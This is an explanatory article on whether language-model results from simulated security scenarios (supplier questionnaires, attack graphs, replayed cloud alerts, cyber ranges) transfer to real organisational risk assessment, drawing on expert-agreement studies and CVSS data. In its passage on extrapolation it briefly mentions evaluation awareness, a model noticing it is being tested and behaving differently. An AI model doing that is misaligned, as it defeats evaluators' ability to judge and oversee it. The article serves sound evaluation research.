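# How Far Results from Simulated Security Scenarios Transfer to Risk Assessment in Real Organisations

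## What a security risk assessment is and what it means for a test result to transfer

A security risk assessment is a judgement of how likely an organisation's computer security is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Organisations make these assessments when they take on a supplier, decide which protections to pay for, or investigate a warning from their monitoring software. Researchers now test whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make them too. Records of real attacks are sensitive, so the tests mostly use invented or reconstructed situations, called scenarios. In some scenarios, the model acts as the attacker instead, so that researchers can find out how much AI attackers threaten organisations.

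Transfer is the degree to which a result from simulated scenarios holds for operational risk assessment in a real organisation. Operational risk assessment means the judgements about likelihood and harm that an organisation makes during its actual work.

### How organisations assess risk

The term "risk assessment" covers several tasks. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to describe defenders' work. The framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Several of these involve judgements about risk. Under "govern", an organisation decides how it will calculate and prioritise risks. Under "identify", it looks for weaknesses and threats, and under "detect", its staff work out whether unusual network activity is an attack. People with different jobs make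 these judgements from very different evidence.

A company that hands its data to a supplier is exposed to some of the supplier's security weaknesses. A reviewer therefore sends the supplier a questionnaire about its protections and rates the answers. The questions often follow a published list of protective measures, called controls. The CIS Controls, for example, are 18 groups of measures from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) deals with supplier questions organised under two international standards, ISO/IEC 27002 and ISO/IEC 27017.

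Fuller assessments combine a form with interviews and technical checks. *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (2026) draws on reports from a cybersecurity clinic whose clients included a roofing company, a childcare provider and a landscaping firm with 160 to 200 staff. The clinic's assessors ask each client 93 questions, some in an interview and the rest in a follow-up questionnaire, and use the answers to guide technical checks. Their report lists the weaknesses they found, the equipment affected, risk ratings and recommended fixes. The client then decides which weaknesses to fix and which to accept.

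Choosing controls is a different problem, because money spent on one is not available for another. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, distinguish qualitative methods, in which experts place risks in simple categories, from quantitative methods, which estimate the likelihood of an attack, the loss it would cause and the effect of each control in numbers. Suppose a company estimates that a successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment, has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $200,000. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a control that halves the chance is worth up to $5,000 a year. However, Malacaria and Zhang point out that accurate estimates of attackers' capability, how well controls work and potential losses are often unavailable.

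Many organisations also have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems and investigates alerts. In alert triage, its analysts decide which alerts are real attacks and which they can close. Their detection rate is the share of real attacks they flag, and their false alarm rate is the share of harmless alerts they flag. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports from operational data that second-tier analysts, who take on the cases needing closer investigation, detect roughly 85 to 90% of real attacks. They dismiss 70 to 80% of harmless alerts, which makes their false alarm rate 20 to 30%. They work under time pressure and with incomplete information. The share of flagged alerts that are real attacks also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all alerts that are real attacks.

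### Four kinds of scenario

Early tests of language models in security looked like exams. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, one preliminary study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common exam in penetration testing, which is breaking into systems with the owner's permission. In a 2024 white paper, the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and OpenAI argued that such results were not enough. An exam mostly tests theoretical knowledge from textbooks, but security work also takes practical knowledge for solving self-contained problems and applied knowledge for reaching broader goals in open-ended situations.

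The white paper's authors made four overall recommendations:

- define the real-world task that the evaluation should capture;
- represent tasks appropriately;
- make the evaluation robust;
- frame the results appropriately.

Framing includes separating capability from risk. In the more detailed advice that the news site OODA Loop reproduced, the authors ask evaluators to state whether they are measuring what a model can do or how much danger it creates. A judgement about danger also needs a threat model, an account of who might attack and how. Shing-hon Lau, one of the authors, wanted evaluators to look beyond the model to the larger system around it and to what people can do with the model's help.

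Carnegie Mellon University reported that nobody at the time had the tools to generate enough practical scenarios or to let a model act on a running system. Researchers have since built many such scenarios and tools, including the 25 incident investigations and 135 triage tasks in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the searchable logs in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and whole simulated company networks.

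Four kinds of scenario matter most for questions about risk. Each needs a reference answer that evaluators can score the model's judgement against. This answer may be a set of expert ratings, a computed optimum, a confirmed verdict or a later outcome.

The simplest kind of simulated scenario is the written questionnaire. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote questions and answers based on the CIS Controls and had five models rate the risk from 0 to 10. They used ratings from 50 security professionals as the reference answer. The evidence in a questionnaire scenario is fixed, so every rater reads the same sentences and nobody can ask a follow-up question or check whether an answer is true.

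An attack graph is a diagram whose points are stages of an intrusion and whose links are the steps between them. Malacaria and Zhang built seven from documented attacks. The smallest has 6 points and 2 routes to the attacker's target, and the largest has 30 points and 44 routes. The model receives the graph, a list of controls with their costs and effects, and a budget, and must choose which controls to buy. Malacaria and Zhang measure the remaining risk by multiplying the attacker's chances of success at each step along a route and taking the highest result over all routes. If one route has two steps with chances of 0.5 and 0.4, an attacker who takes it succeeds with probability 0.2. If the only other route is a single step with a chance of 0.3, the risk is 0.3, and spending more on the two-step route would not lower it.

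The reference answer is the affordable set of controls that minimises this number, and a program can compute it. An attack graph therefore fixes the routes, the costs and the effectiveness of every control, all of which a real organisation would have to find out or guess. Malacaria and Zhang call their optimum a reference for structured reasoning because nobody can observe the true effectiveness of the controls.

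Recorded alerts are closer to a SOC's daily work. Begimher and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, took 129 anonymised incident patterns from internal response records and replayed them in cloud accounts set up for the purpose. They used a language model to vary surface details such as resource names and regions, and 794 cases remained after security engineers rejected about 15% of the variations. The model being tested searches the resulting logs and decides whether each alert is a real attack. The attacks, their traces and the mix of cases are all fixed, with 475 real attacks and 319 harmless alerts, so the base rate of real attacks is about 60%. Begimher and colleagues consider the share of harmless alerts close to what live monitoring produces, though they also turned some historical false alarms into real attacks by replaying malicious actions in the same setting.

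A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attack and defence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, in which an AI model attacks an imitation corporate network and tries to take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and the score depends on how many milestones the model reaches. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, moved to ranges after using security puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it moved because the puzzles lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

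A range fixes the layout of the network, its weak points and any defences, which may be slight. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the ranges the Institute used to test Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A score from such a range is evidence about how well AI can attack. It can help an organisation judge the threat it faces, but it is very little evidence of whether the organisation could hand its own assessments to a model.

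### From a score to a decision

Educational testing has long faced a similar problem, because examiners also use artificial tasks to predict real performance. In the measurement theorist Michael Kane's argument-based account, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than to the test itself. Anyone who proposes an interpretation or use has to defend the inferences that lead to it. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains this approach for simulation-based tests of health professionals, and notes that people rarely want to know how someone performs in the simulator for its own sake. Kane's four inferences fit security scenarios well.

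Scoring is the inference from a model's answer to a score for that answer. For example, a model rates a supplier's backup arrangements 2 out of 10, and an evaluator scores that rating by comparing it with a reference answer. If the reference answer is poor, the score is unreliable, however carefully the evaluator makes the comparison.

Generalisation means using a model's score to predict how it would do on similar scenarios. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this: the test data are independent of the model, so it has not trained on them; the cases are a random sample from one population; and there are enough of them. Seven attack graphs are a small, non-random sample of the attacks that organisations face. Researchers can learn something about the limits of a score through difficulty scaling, which means making scenarios harder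 along a measured dimension to see where performance falls.

Most doubts about transfer concern extrapolation, the inference from scenarios to real work. Real evidence may be missing or misleading in ways the scenario's evidence was not. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The most direct check is a shadow trial, in which an organisation runs the model on live cases without acting on its output, then compares that output with what the organisation later establishes about those cases.

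The remaining inference, from real work to a decision, can fail even when the measurement is good. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Its results are reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often does not help. Similarly, a triage model might recognise attacks accurately and still be a bad purchase if the analysts would have caught those attacks anyway.

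Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that good studies of each step in an argument may not combine to support its conclusion, because one study's finding may not be what the next step assumes. For example, one study might show that models rate questionnaires much as experts do, and another that analysts triage alerts faster with a model's help. Both are about "risk assessment", but the triage result does not build on the questionnaire result. Reynolds also cites a case from law, in which vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found such content for more than 17% of queries.

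Transfer overlaps largely with two older terms, external validity and construct validity. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the conditions of the study. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure, called the construct. (A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring method.) *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a model's capability is a construct because it cannot be measured directly as a person's height can. Different tests of the same capability should therefore broadly agree. If questionnaires and attack graphs rank the same models quite differently, "ability to assess risk" may be a label for several abilities.

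Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% used constructed tasks at least in part. Just over half offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison most important for extrapolation. The review covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks and ends in 2024, so the figures may not hold for today's security benchmarks. They do suggest that a security team should not assume a benchmark's results have been compared with a more realistic setting.

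### Rank, level and decision transfer

Whether a result transfers depends on which part of it an organisation wants to use. For example, a model and a company's own reviewers might both rate the same three suppliers from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk), with the company rejecting any supplier that scores above 4.

| Supplier | Model's score | Reviewers' score | Decision using the model | Decision using the reviewers |
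|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | accept | accept |
| B | 2 | 5 | accept | reject |
| C | 3 | 8 | accept | reject |

Both columns of scores put the suppliers in the same order, so there is rank transfer. There is no level transfer, because the model's scores are 2, 3 and 5 points lower than the reviewers'. There is no decision transfer either, because with the model's scores the company accepts two suppliers that its reviewers would have rejected. The model's scores would have been adequate if the company only wanted to know which supplier to inspect first.

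The company could correct its decisions by moving the cut-off. If it rejected every supplier that the model scored above 1, it would make the same choices as its reviewers. But it knows where to put the cut-off only because the reviewers have already scored these suppliers, and a cut-off that works for three suppliers may not work for a fourth. Decisions can also agree when the model ranks the suppliers in the wrong order. If the model had given B an 8 and C a 5, the company would still have rejected both.

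There is good evidence from another field that a ranking can transfer even when the scores do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition models. When another team gathered new photographs by closely following the original method, the models did about 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

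That ranking compares models with each other, which is useful to an organisation choosing between two products. An organisation that wants a model to sort its suppliers or alerts needs the model to put those cases in the right order, and a stable ranking of models is no evidence that any of them does.

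## Judging a model's risk ratings when no true answer is known

An evaluator can't check whether a model ranks suppliers correctly by risk without knowing the correct ranking, which usually nobody knows. A supplier that goes five years without a breach may have been safe or merely lucky. Researchers therefore often compare a model's ratings with those of experts and treat any difference as the model's error. The comparison by Pinto and colleagues, which resembles an ordinary supplier review, shows what this method can and cannot establish.

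### Eighteen answers about one supplier

Pinto and colleagues asked each rater to act as a security analyst at a medium-sized company that holds sensitive customer information. In the scenario, a partner that needs access to the company's network has answered 18 questions, one for each group of CIS Controls. The rater scores the risk from 0 (low) to 10 (high).

The researchers studied real assessments before writing the partner's answers. They noticed that companies usually describe their security favourably while admitting some limits, so they wrote the fictional answers the same way. The partner's hardware inventory covers about 98% of its equipment. Its software inventory covers about 85%, and staff update it by hand. It can restore critical data within eight hours, and all employees take security training once a year.

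Fifty people rated the answers in an online form. Half had at least ten years' experience, and 32 were at senior or expert level. Only 21 worked in information security at the time, five of them in risk management. Most of the others worked in other areas of technology, such as software or infrastructure. Five models received the same material, and the researchers averaged each model's ratings over five separate conversations.

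The models' average rating was 1.94 and the people's was 3.60. The researchers also calculated the correlation between each model's 18 ratings and the people's 18 average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's averages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 | 0.82 |
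| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| All five models | 1.94 | 0.81 |
| 50 people | 3.60 | |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings followed the pattern of the human ratings most closely, even though they were almost two points lower on average. It looks as though the model's ranking of risks transfers but the level of its ratings does not. Pinto and colleagues conclude that models underestimate risk and should support experts rather than replace them.

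Newer models have since replaced all five, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the models a company could buy today. If the study were repeated with any other model, a gap would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

### What the correlation leaves open

All 18 answers describe the same supplier, so the correlation is evidence about whether models and people rate the same parts of its security as riskier. It cannot show whether they would rank different suppliers in the same order. A model could identify the weakest area of every supplier and still be unable to tell a weak supplier from a strong one.

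Pinto and colleagues did vary the supplier in a preliminary test, giving the models four sets of simplified answers: all "yes", all "no", mostly "yes" and mostly "no". They report that all five models rated these sets coherently. But it is easy to tell a supplier with no protections from one with every protection, and real suppliers usually differ much less.

The correlation also depends heavily on one answer, which described the most obvious weakness, an incomplete, hand-updated software inventory. Both groups gave it their highest average rating (4.26 from the models and 5.50 from the people). Without it, the correlation between the published averages falls from 0.81 to about 0.66, because the models and the people agreed less about the other 17 answers, most of which described good practice.

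Averaging also hides disagreement between individuals. The people's ratings of a given answer had a standard deviation (a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their average) of 2.44 points, which is larger than the 1.66-point gap between the people and the models. Suppose half of a group rates one answer 2 and another 6, while the other half rates them 6 and 3. The group's averages are 4 and 4.5. A model that rates the answers 1 and 2 puts them in the same order as the averages, but half of the group ranks them the other way. Most companies don't have 50 reviewers whose ratings they can average, so they need to know how closely a model agrees with individual reviewers.

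### Why adding 1.66 does not repair the scores

If models rate 1.66 points too low on average, a company that added 1.66 to every rating would leave some too high and others still too low, because the gap ranges from 0.28 points for staff training to 2.52 for the hardware inventory. Four of the 18 answers show the result.

| Answer | Models' average | After adding 1.66 | People's average | Remaining difference |
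|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inventory | 1.18 | 2.84 | 3.70 | 0.86 too low |
| Secure configuration | 1.28 | 2.94 | 3.70 | 0.76 too low |
| Software inventory | 4.26 | 5.92 | 5.50 | 0.42 too high |
| Staff training | 3.52 | 5.18 | 3.80 | 1.38 too high |

The people thought the hardware inventory and staff training were about equally risky. The models' ratings for them are still 2.34 points apart after the correction, because it adds the same constant to every rating. If the company followed up every answer rated above 5, it would ask about staff training if it used the corrected ratings but not if it used the people's.

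A formula that also shrank the differences between the models' ratings would fit better, but even the best straight-line formula for these 18 answers would leave about a third of the variation in people's averages unexplained. The formula, like a moved cut-off, might also not work for the next supplier.

To explain why models and people differ, Pinto and colleagues suggest that models may understand external threats, such as those from third parties, better than internal processes, such as keeping an inventory. The gap for managing third parties is fairly small, at 0.86 points, which fits this explanation. But the smallest gap is for staff training, which is an internal process. The study has one answer for each subject, so it cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the wording.

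### Whether the models underestimated the risk

In the study, the models' ratings were below the average rating of 50 people. "Underestimate" means that they were below the true risk, and that stronger claim is justified only if there is good reason to think the people's average was closer to the truth.

The rating scale makes differences between raters hard to interpret. Its ends stand for low and high risk, but nothing defines a 3 in terms of the chance of a breach or the size of a loss. Two raters could expect the same number of breaches, yet one could rate the risk 2 and the other 4. They may also treat missing information differently. A cautious analyst may add a point or two because nobody has checked the supplier's description of itself, while a model may take the supplier's answers as true. The study cannot show whether differences in ratings come from these causes or from a real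 failure to recognise danger.

The size of the gap also depends on which people the model is compared with. Senior and expert staff gave an average rating of 3.87, and less senior staff gave 3.12. ChatGPT 5 averaged 2.92, much closer to the less senior group than that group was to the senior one. In their text, Pinto and colleagues report a p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work) below 0.001 for every model compared with less senior staff. However, their table gives 0.319 for ChatGPT 5, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The text is therefore wrong about ChatGPT 5, and there is no good evidence that it rated lower than less senior staff.

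In the study by Pinto and colleagues, senior staff disagreed among themselves about risk as much as less experienced staff did. The paper says that more experienced people rate risk higher and more consistently, but its tables give an average standard deviation of 2.41 for both groups. Consistency is therefore no reason to trust the senior staff's ratings more. Those ratings may still have been right on average, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

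### How consistently experts rate risk

The best evidence on expert ratings comes from a narrower task, scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities. The industry standard is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs special access, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Severity is only one part of risk, and the organisation that maintains CVSS warns against using the score to measure risk. But CVSS raters have definitions, a user guide and worked examples, so they probably agree more than raters using an open scale from 0 to 10.

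Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four vulnerabilities each. For one website vulnerability, the raters had to decide whether an attack required any action by a user. Visiting the page counts as an action in the official examples, but only 58% of raters chose that answer. Raters also had to judge whether an attack could harm parts of a system beyond the vulnerable one. One rater compared asking ten people about this to "10 coin tosses", and raters split roughly 60 to 40 on it for all five vulnerabilities that the researchers examined.

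Nine months later, 59 of the raters each scored two of their original vulnerabilities again. Of these raters, 68% put at least one vulnerability in a different severity category, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed category. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the officially correct answers, although an earlier study had found that experience helped. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better.

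Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as difficult, so their figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday scoring. But disagreement was also common in a much larger comparison. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from software companies and other organisations that publish their own. Of the 43,997 vulnerabilities with scores from both, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores.

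Some of those conflicts are legitimate. A company may give a vulnerability a lower score because its product has a protective setting on by default. Analysts at the national database told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst case when information is missing. Neither reason explains all the disagreement. Microsoft published 159 groups of vulnerabilities with the same description, type of weakness and affected product, and its own scores differed within 75 of those groups.

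Sources have agreed more closely since 2025, but researchers still build scoring tools from data that includes older scores. When Zhang and colleagues trained machine-learning models on scores from one source and tested them on another, accuracy dropped by up to 40%. They suggest that such a model may learn one organisation's appetite for risk rather than severity. Comparisons with expert ratings have the same weakness, because a model can match one group of experts by reproducing their rating habits and then appear inaccurate when compared with another group.

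Experts can agree much more closely when they have precise instructions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, had eight people from universities and industry rate threats. They practised on two examples and then answered 21 detailed questions about each threat, without choosing a severity level themselves. The levels calculated from their answers matched those of the original rater in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Broad levels are easier to agree on than exact scores, and the percentage is not corrected for agreement by chance. Even so, the agreement is much closer than in the supplier ratings.

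*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) comes closer to the supplier task, because its two assessors rated the strength of security controls. They scored 30 items from 0 to 3, giving the same score on 60% and scores within one level of each other on 97%. Most of their disagreements arose where documents described a control but the assessors had no separate evidence that it was in force, as is the case for every answer in a supplier questionnaire.

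These results suggest that it is fairer to compare a model's ratings with those of individual reviewers than with an average. A company can have two reviewers rate the same suppliers separately and measure how far apart their ratings are. If the reviewers typically differ by two points, a model that typically differs from each of them by two points agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. This comparison does not show whether any of the three is right.

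### Other comparisons between models and people

In *Automating Cyber Risk Assessment With Public LLMs*, Unal and Celiktas (2026) had ten senior analysts and two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, assess 15 cases using the same definitions. Twelve cases recreated well-known incidents, and three placed the same software vulnerability in different organisations. For each case, the raters chose from fixed options for factors such as the attacker's resources and the sensitivity of the industry. A program then calculated a score from 0 to 10, using weights from a survey of 101 professionals.

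GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' median scores and differed from them by an average of 0.60 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the correlation was 0.94 and the average difference was 0.66 points. Fixed options and calculated scores leave little room for people and models to use the scale differently, so this agreement is strong evidence that the models could apply the definitions as the analysts did. A high correlation is also easier to obtain when cases differ widely, and these ranged from a disconnected office computer to an attack on an energy pipeline.

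Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings averaged 0.56 points higher than the experts', and GPT-4o's averaged 0.15 points lower. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that Unal and Celiktas told the models to choose the more severe option whenever the evidence was ambiguous. Language models therefore don't always give lower ratings than experts, and the instructions and scale can change the size and direction of the gap.

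Unal and Celiktas say that their expert scores are not an absolute ground truth, and one of their tests shows why agreement with those scores is not enough to judge a model. They had given the models extra rules for special situations, such as a computer with no network connection. When they switched these rules off, GPT-4o's average difference from the experts on the 15 main cases fell from 0.61 to 0.40. But in two additional cases, a false alarm and a disconnected server, both models gave scores of about 8.6 without the rules, even though the background information showed that the danger was much lower. The version without the rules would have seemed better if it had been compared with the experts only on the main cases.

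*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) used completed risk analyses from an Italian security company as the reference. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now of mainly historical interest, but the design is useful. Two people and several versions of the models looked for threats and weaknesses in 357 short samples from the analyses. Three reviewers checked the results and could add a risk to the reference answer if they decided the original analysis had missed it.

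The people were right in 86% of their judgements, compared with 57% for the standard models. Both found about 89% of the risks in the reference answers, but the models raised more false alarms. About 89% of the risks that the people reported were genuine, compared with only 51% of those that the models reported. These models reported risk too readily, the opposite of what Pinto and colleagues found. A version of GPT-3.5 trained further on the company's own analyses reached 83% accuracy, which again suggests that a model can learn to judge risk as a particular organisation does.

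In 18% of scenarios, the reviewers also accepted new risks that the standard models had found. For versions that could look up laws and standards, the figure was 52%. Without the reviewers, Esposito and colleagues would have counted these correct findings as errors. The two people found no new risks, but they had only three and five years' experience, so the study does not show that models find risks that senior analysts would miss.

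Some comparisons use probabilities, which have a clearer meaning than points on a scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared models' estimates with those of human experts for a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The researchers nevertheless suspect that the models' figures understate the total risk. Small errors in the same direction can compound when a calculation multiplies several probabilities. If each of five probabilities is 6% too low, their product is about 27% too low.

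The same study includes a check for inconsistency that an evaluator can run without knowing the right probabilities. As the tasks in the risk model became more difficult, the risk implied by the experts' estimates rose steadily, while the risk implied by the language models' estimates sometimes fell.

None of these comparisons measures whether practitioners would rely on a model's work. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), a study in forestry, none of the experts surveyed found a model-written assessment trustworthy.

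### What each reference answer can establish

Expert averages are only one of the four main kinds of reference answer. Each supports a different claim about a model.

| Reference answer | What agreement can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Expert average | The model rates cases much as this group does on average | That the group is right, or that the model agrees with individual experts |
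| Computed optimum | The model solved the problem as stated | That the numbers in the problem describe a real organisation |
| Adjudicated verdict | The model reached the conclusion that reviewers settled on after examining the case | That the reviewers missed nothing |
| Later outcome | Over many cases, higher ratings went with more incidents | That the rating of any single case was right |

An expert average is most useful when an organisation wants to reproduce its experts' policy. If a bank has decided how cautious to be about suppliers, it can reasonably check whether a model applies the same caution, though this will not show whether the policy prevents breaches. Sometimes there is little else to compare a model's ratings with. Even CVSS rests on expert opinion, and NIST (2022), the US standards institute, tested how well the CVSS formula captured the opinion of the system's own maintainers.

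A computed optimum, such as the one Malacaria and Zhang used for their attack graphs, removes disagreement between experts only because the problem's numbers are given in advance.

The value of an adjudicated verdict depends on what the reviewers are deciding. Whether an alert came from an attack is a question of fact. Investigators can sometimes settle it from records, and researchers know the answer for certain if they carried out the attack themselves. But reviewers' judgement that a supplier poses a high risk is still an opinion, even after three people have discussed it. Discussion can correct oversights, as it did for Esposito and colleagues, but it can also give too much weight to the most senior person's opinion.

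Only later outcomes can show whether ratings predict real harm, but they are easy to misread. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products and found very little agreement between them, partly because the systems measure different things, including severity, urgency and the likelihood of an attack. One of them, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Among vulnerabilities added to a US government list of those known to have been used in attacks, fewer than 20% had received a probability above 50% before they were listed.

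Koscinski and colleagues conclude that the system rarely predicted attacks. It did give few strong warnings, but its probabilities could still have been accurate. If it gave 1,000 vulnerabilities a 5% chance each and attackers used 50 of them, its estimates would be accurate even though none was above 50%. A better test is to group the vulnerabilities by estimated probability and check whether attackers used about that share of each group.

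An insurer could run a similar test on questionnaires, because it has the answers companies gave when they applied for cover and learns which companies later made claims. It could check whether companies with weaker answers claimed more often than others of similar size in the same industry, and whether a model's ratings predicted claims better than those of the insurer's staff. This would test the questionnaire as well as the rater. If the answers have little connection with later incidents, a model and an expert could give identical ratings and both predict incidents poorly.

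The insurer would have to interpret the results carefully. It may have refused the applicants with the worst answers, so it would never see their claims. Other companies may have fixed their weaknesses after the assessment, which would make an accurate warning look like a false alarm. Claims also leave out breaches that nobody noticed or reported.

The test would need many companies too, because breaches are fairly rare. Suppose a model's ratings imply that 2% of suppliers will have a breach in the next year, and the reviewers' ratings imply 4%. A company with 100 suppliers would expect two breaches if the model is right and four if the reviewers are. Three breaches would be almost no evidence for either. With 5,000 suppliers, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and chance would be very unlikely to hide the difference. An insurer may have records on that many companies, but a single company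 reviewing its own suppliers almost certainly does not.

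## What a scenario leaves out of the evidence

Alert triage has a correct answer, unlike most risk ratings, but analysts can find it only from records and other information about the organisation. In a scenario, the designers decide what information there is, and it is usually tidier than what analysts have in a real organisation.

### The steps of an investigation

Suppose a company's monitoring software raises an alert at 2:14 a.m. because an accountant's account has copied 4,000 files from a server. A criminal may be using a stolen password, or a contractor may be moving the files to a new server and using the accountant's account because it already has access. An analyst normally takes four steps to find out which.

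An analyst starts by reading the alert, which gives the time, the machine, the account and the rule that triggered it. Triage tests also start with an alert, so they leave out any attack that the monitoring software missed. A real company may have no monitoring software on the attacked server, in which case nobody investigates.

Next, the analyst searches for related records, such as where the account logged in from and what it did afterwards. A scenario's logs usually cover the whole attack. A real company may never have collected logs from the server, may have deleted them after 30 days to save space, or may not have noticed that its logging software had stopped working. The server's clock may also be wrong. If it is an hour slow, copying logged at 2:14 really happened at 3:14, and a search for logins shortly before 2:14 will miss the relevant one.

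The analyst then checks who uses the server, what it is for, what the account normally does and whether anyone had planned work for that night. The designers of a scenario know all this because they built the network, though they may not tell the model. A real company's list of machines may be years out of date. The contractor's manager may have approved the move by phone without recording it, so the only evidence is the memory of a colleague whom the analyst has to think of asking.

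Finally, the analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for further investigation. A test checks this decision against a hidden label, but in a company a closed alert may get no further review, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* points out, so a mistake may go undiscovered.

### Real incidents rebuilt in the cloud

SIR-Bench, the set of 794 cloud cases that Begimher and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps more of this evidence than many tests. For each case, a program sets up a cloud account with storage, permissions and virtual machines similar to those in the original incident. It then carries out the attack from a separate account, with the events in their original order but less time between them. The cloud service logs these actions as it would log a real attacker's, so nobody has to invent the records.

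The harmless cases include routine administration that looks like an attack, storage that a company deliberately made public, and access by a business partner. Begimher and colleagues made sure that an investigation of each one would find clear evidence of harmless intent. The contractor whose manager approved the work by phone would therefore not appear in the test, because an investigation would find no such evidence.

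A model could do well on verdicts alone by learning that certain kinds of alert are usually real attacks. Begimher and colleagues therefore also score "novel findings", which are facts that were not in the alert, that the model had to search for, and that help show whether an attack took place. For example, if an alert reports that someone used a stolen access key, a novel finding might be that the intruder then opened a particular storage folder. Engineers listed the findings they expected from each case, and a program compared the wording of the model's report with that list. The engineers removed findings that seemed unreasonable to expect from the available logs, but gaps in the logs could still lower this score.

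Begimher and colleagues tested one system, their own investigation agent, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Type of alert | Attacks detected | Harmless alerts dismissed | Expected novel findings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
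| All cases, as published | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |

Two of the overall figures do not match the rows above them. The four categories imply that the agent dismissed about 219 of the 319 harmless alerts, which is 69% rather than the reported 73.4%. The overall figure for novel findings equals the highest category figure, so it can't be an average of all four, which would be about 34%. The overall detection rate matches its categories.

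The results for malicious files best show what happens when evidence is missing. The agent could search only CloudTrail, which logs actions taken on a cloud account but not what programs do inside a virtual machine, where a malicious file runs. The agent reported few of the expected findings in these cases, which Begimher and colleagues attribute to the missing records. It still labelled 96.3% of the attacks correctly, but it also labelled more than half of the harmless alerts as attacks. It seems to have assumed the worst when it had little evidence, so its high detection rate here is probably due more to caution than to successful investigation.

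Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with second-tier analysts, whose detection rate they put at 85 to 90%, but no analyst worked on the 794 cases. They attribute the figures to "SOC operational data" without giving a source, the number of analysts or a description of the alerts. Detection rates from live work also leave out attacks that nobody discovered, which would make the analysts look better than they were. On the other hand, time pressure and incomplete information would have made their work harder than the agent's. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence that the agent investigates better than people do. Even a reliable comparison would not show how useful the agent is in a queue with a much lower share of real attacks than the 60% in this test.

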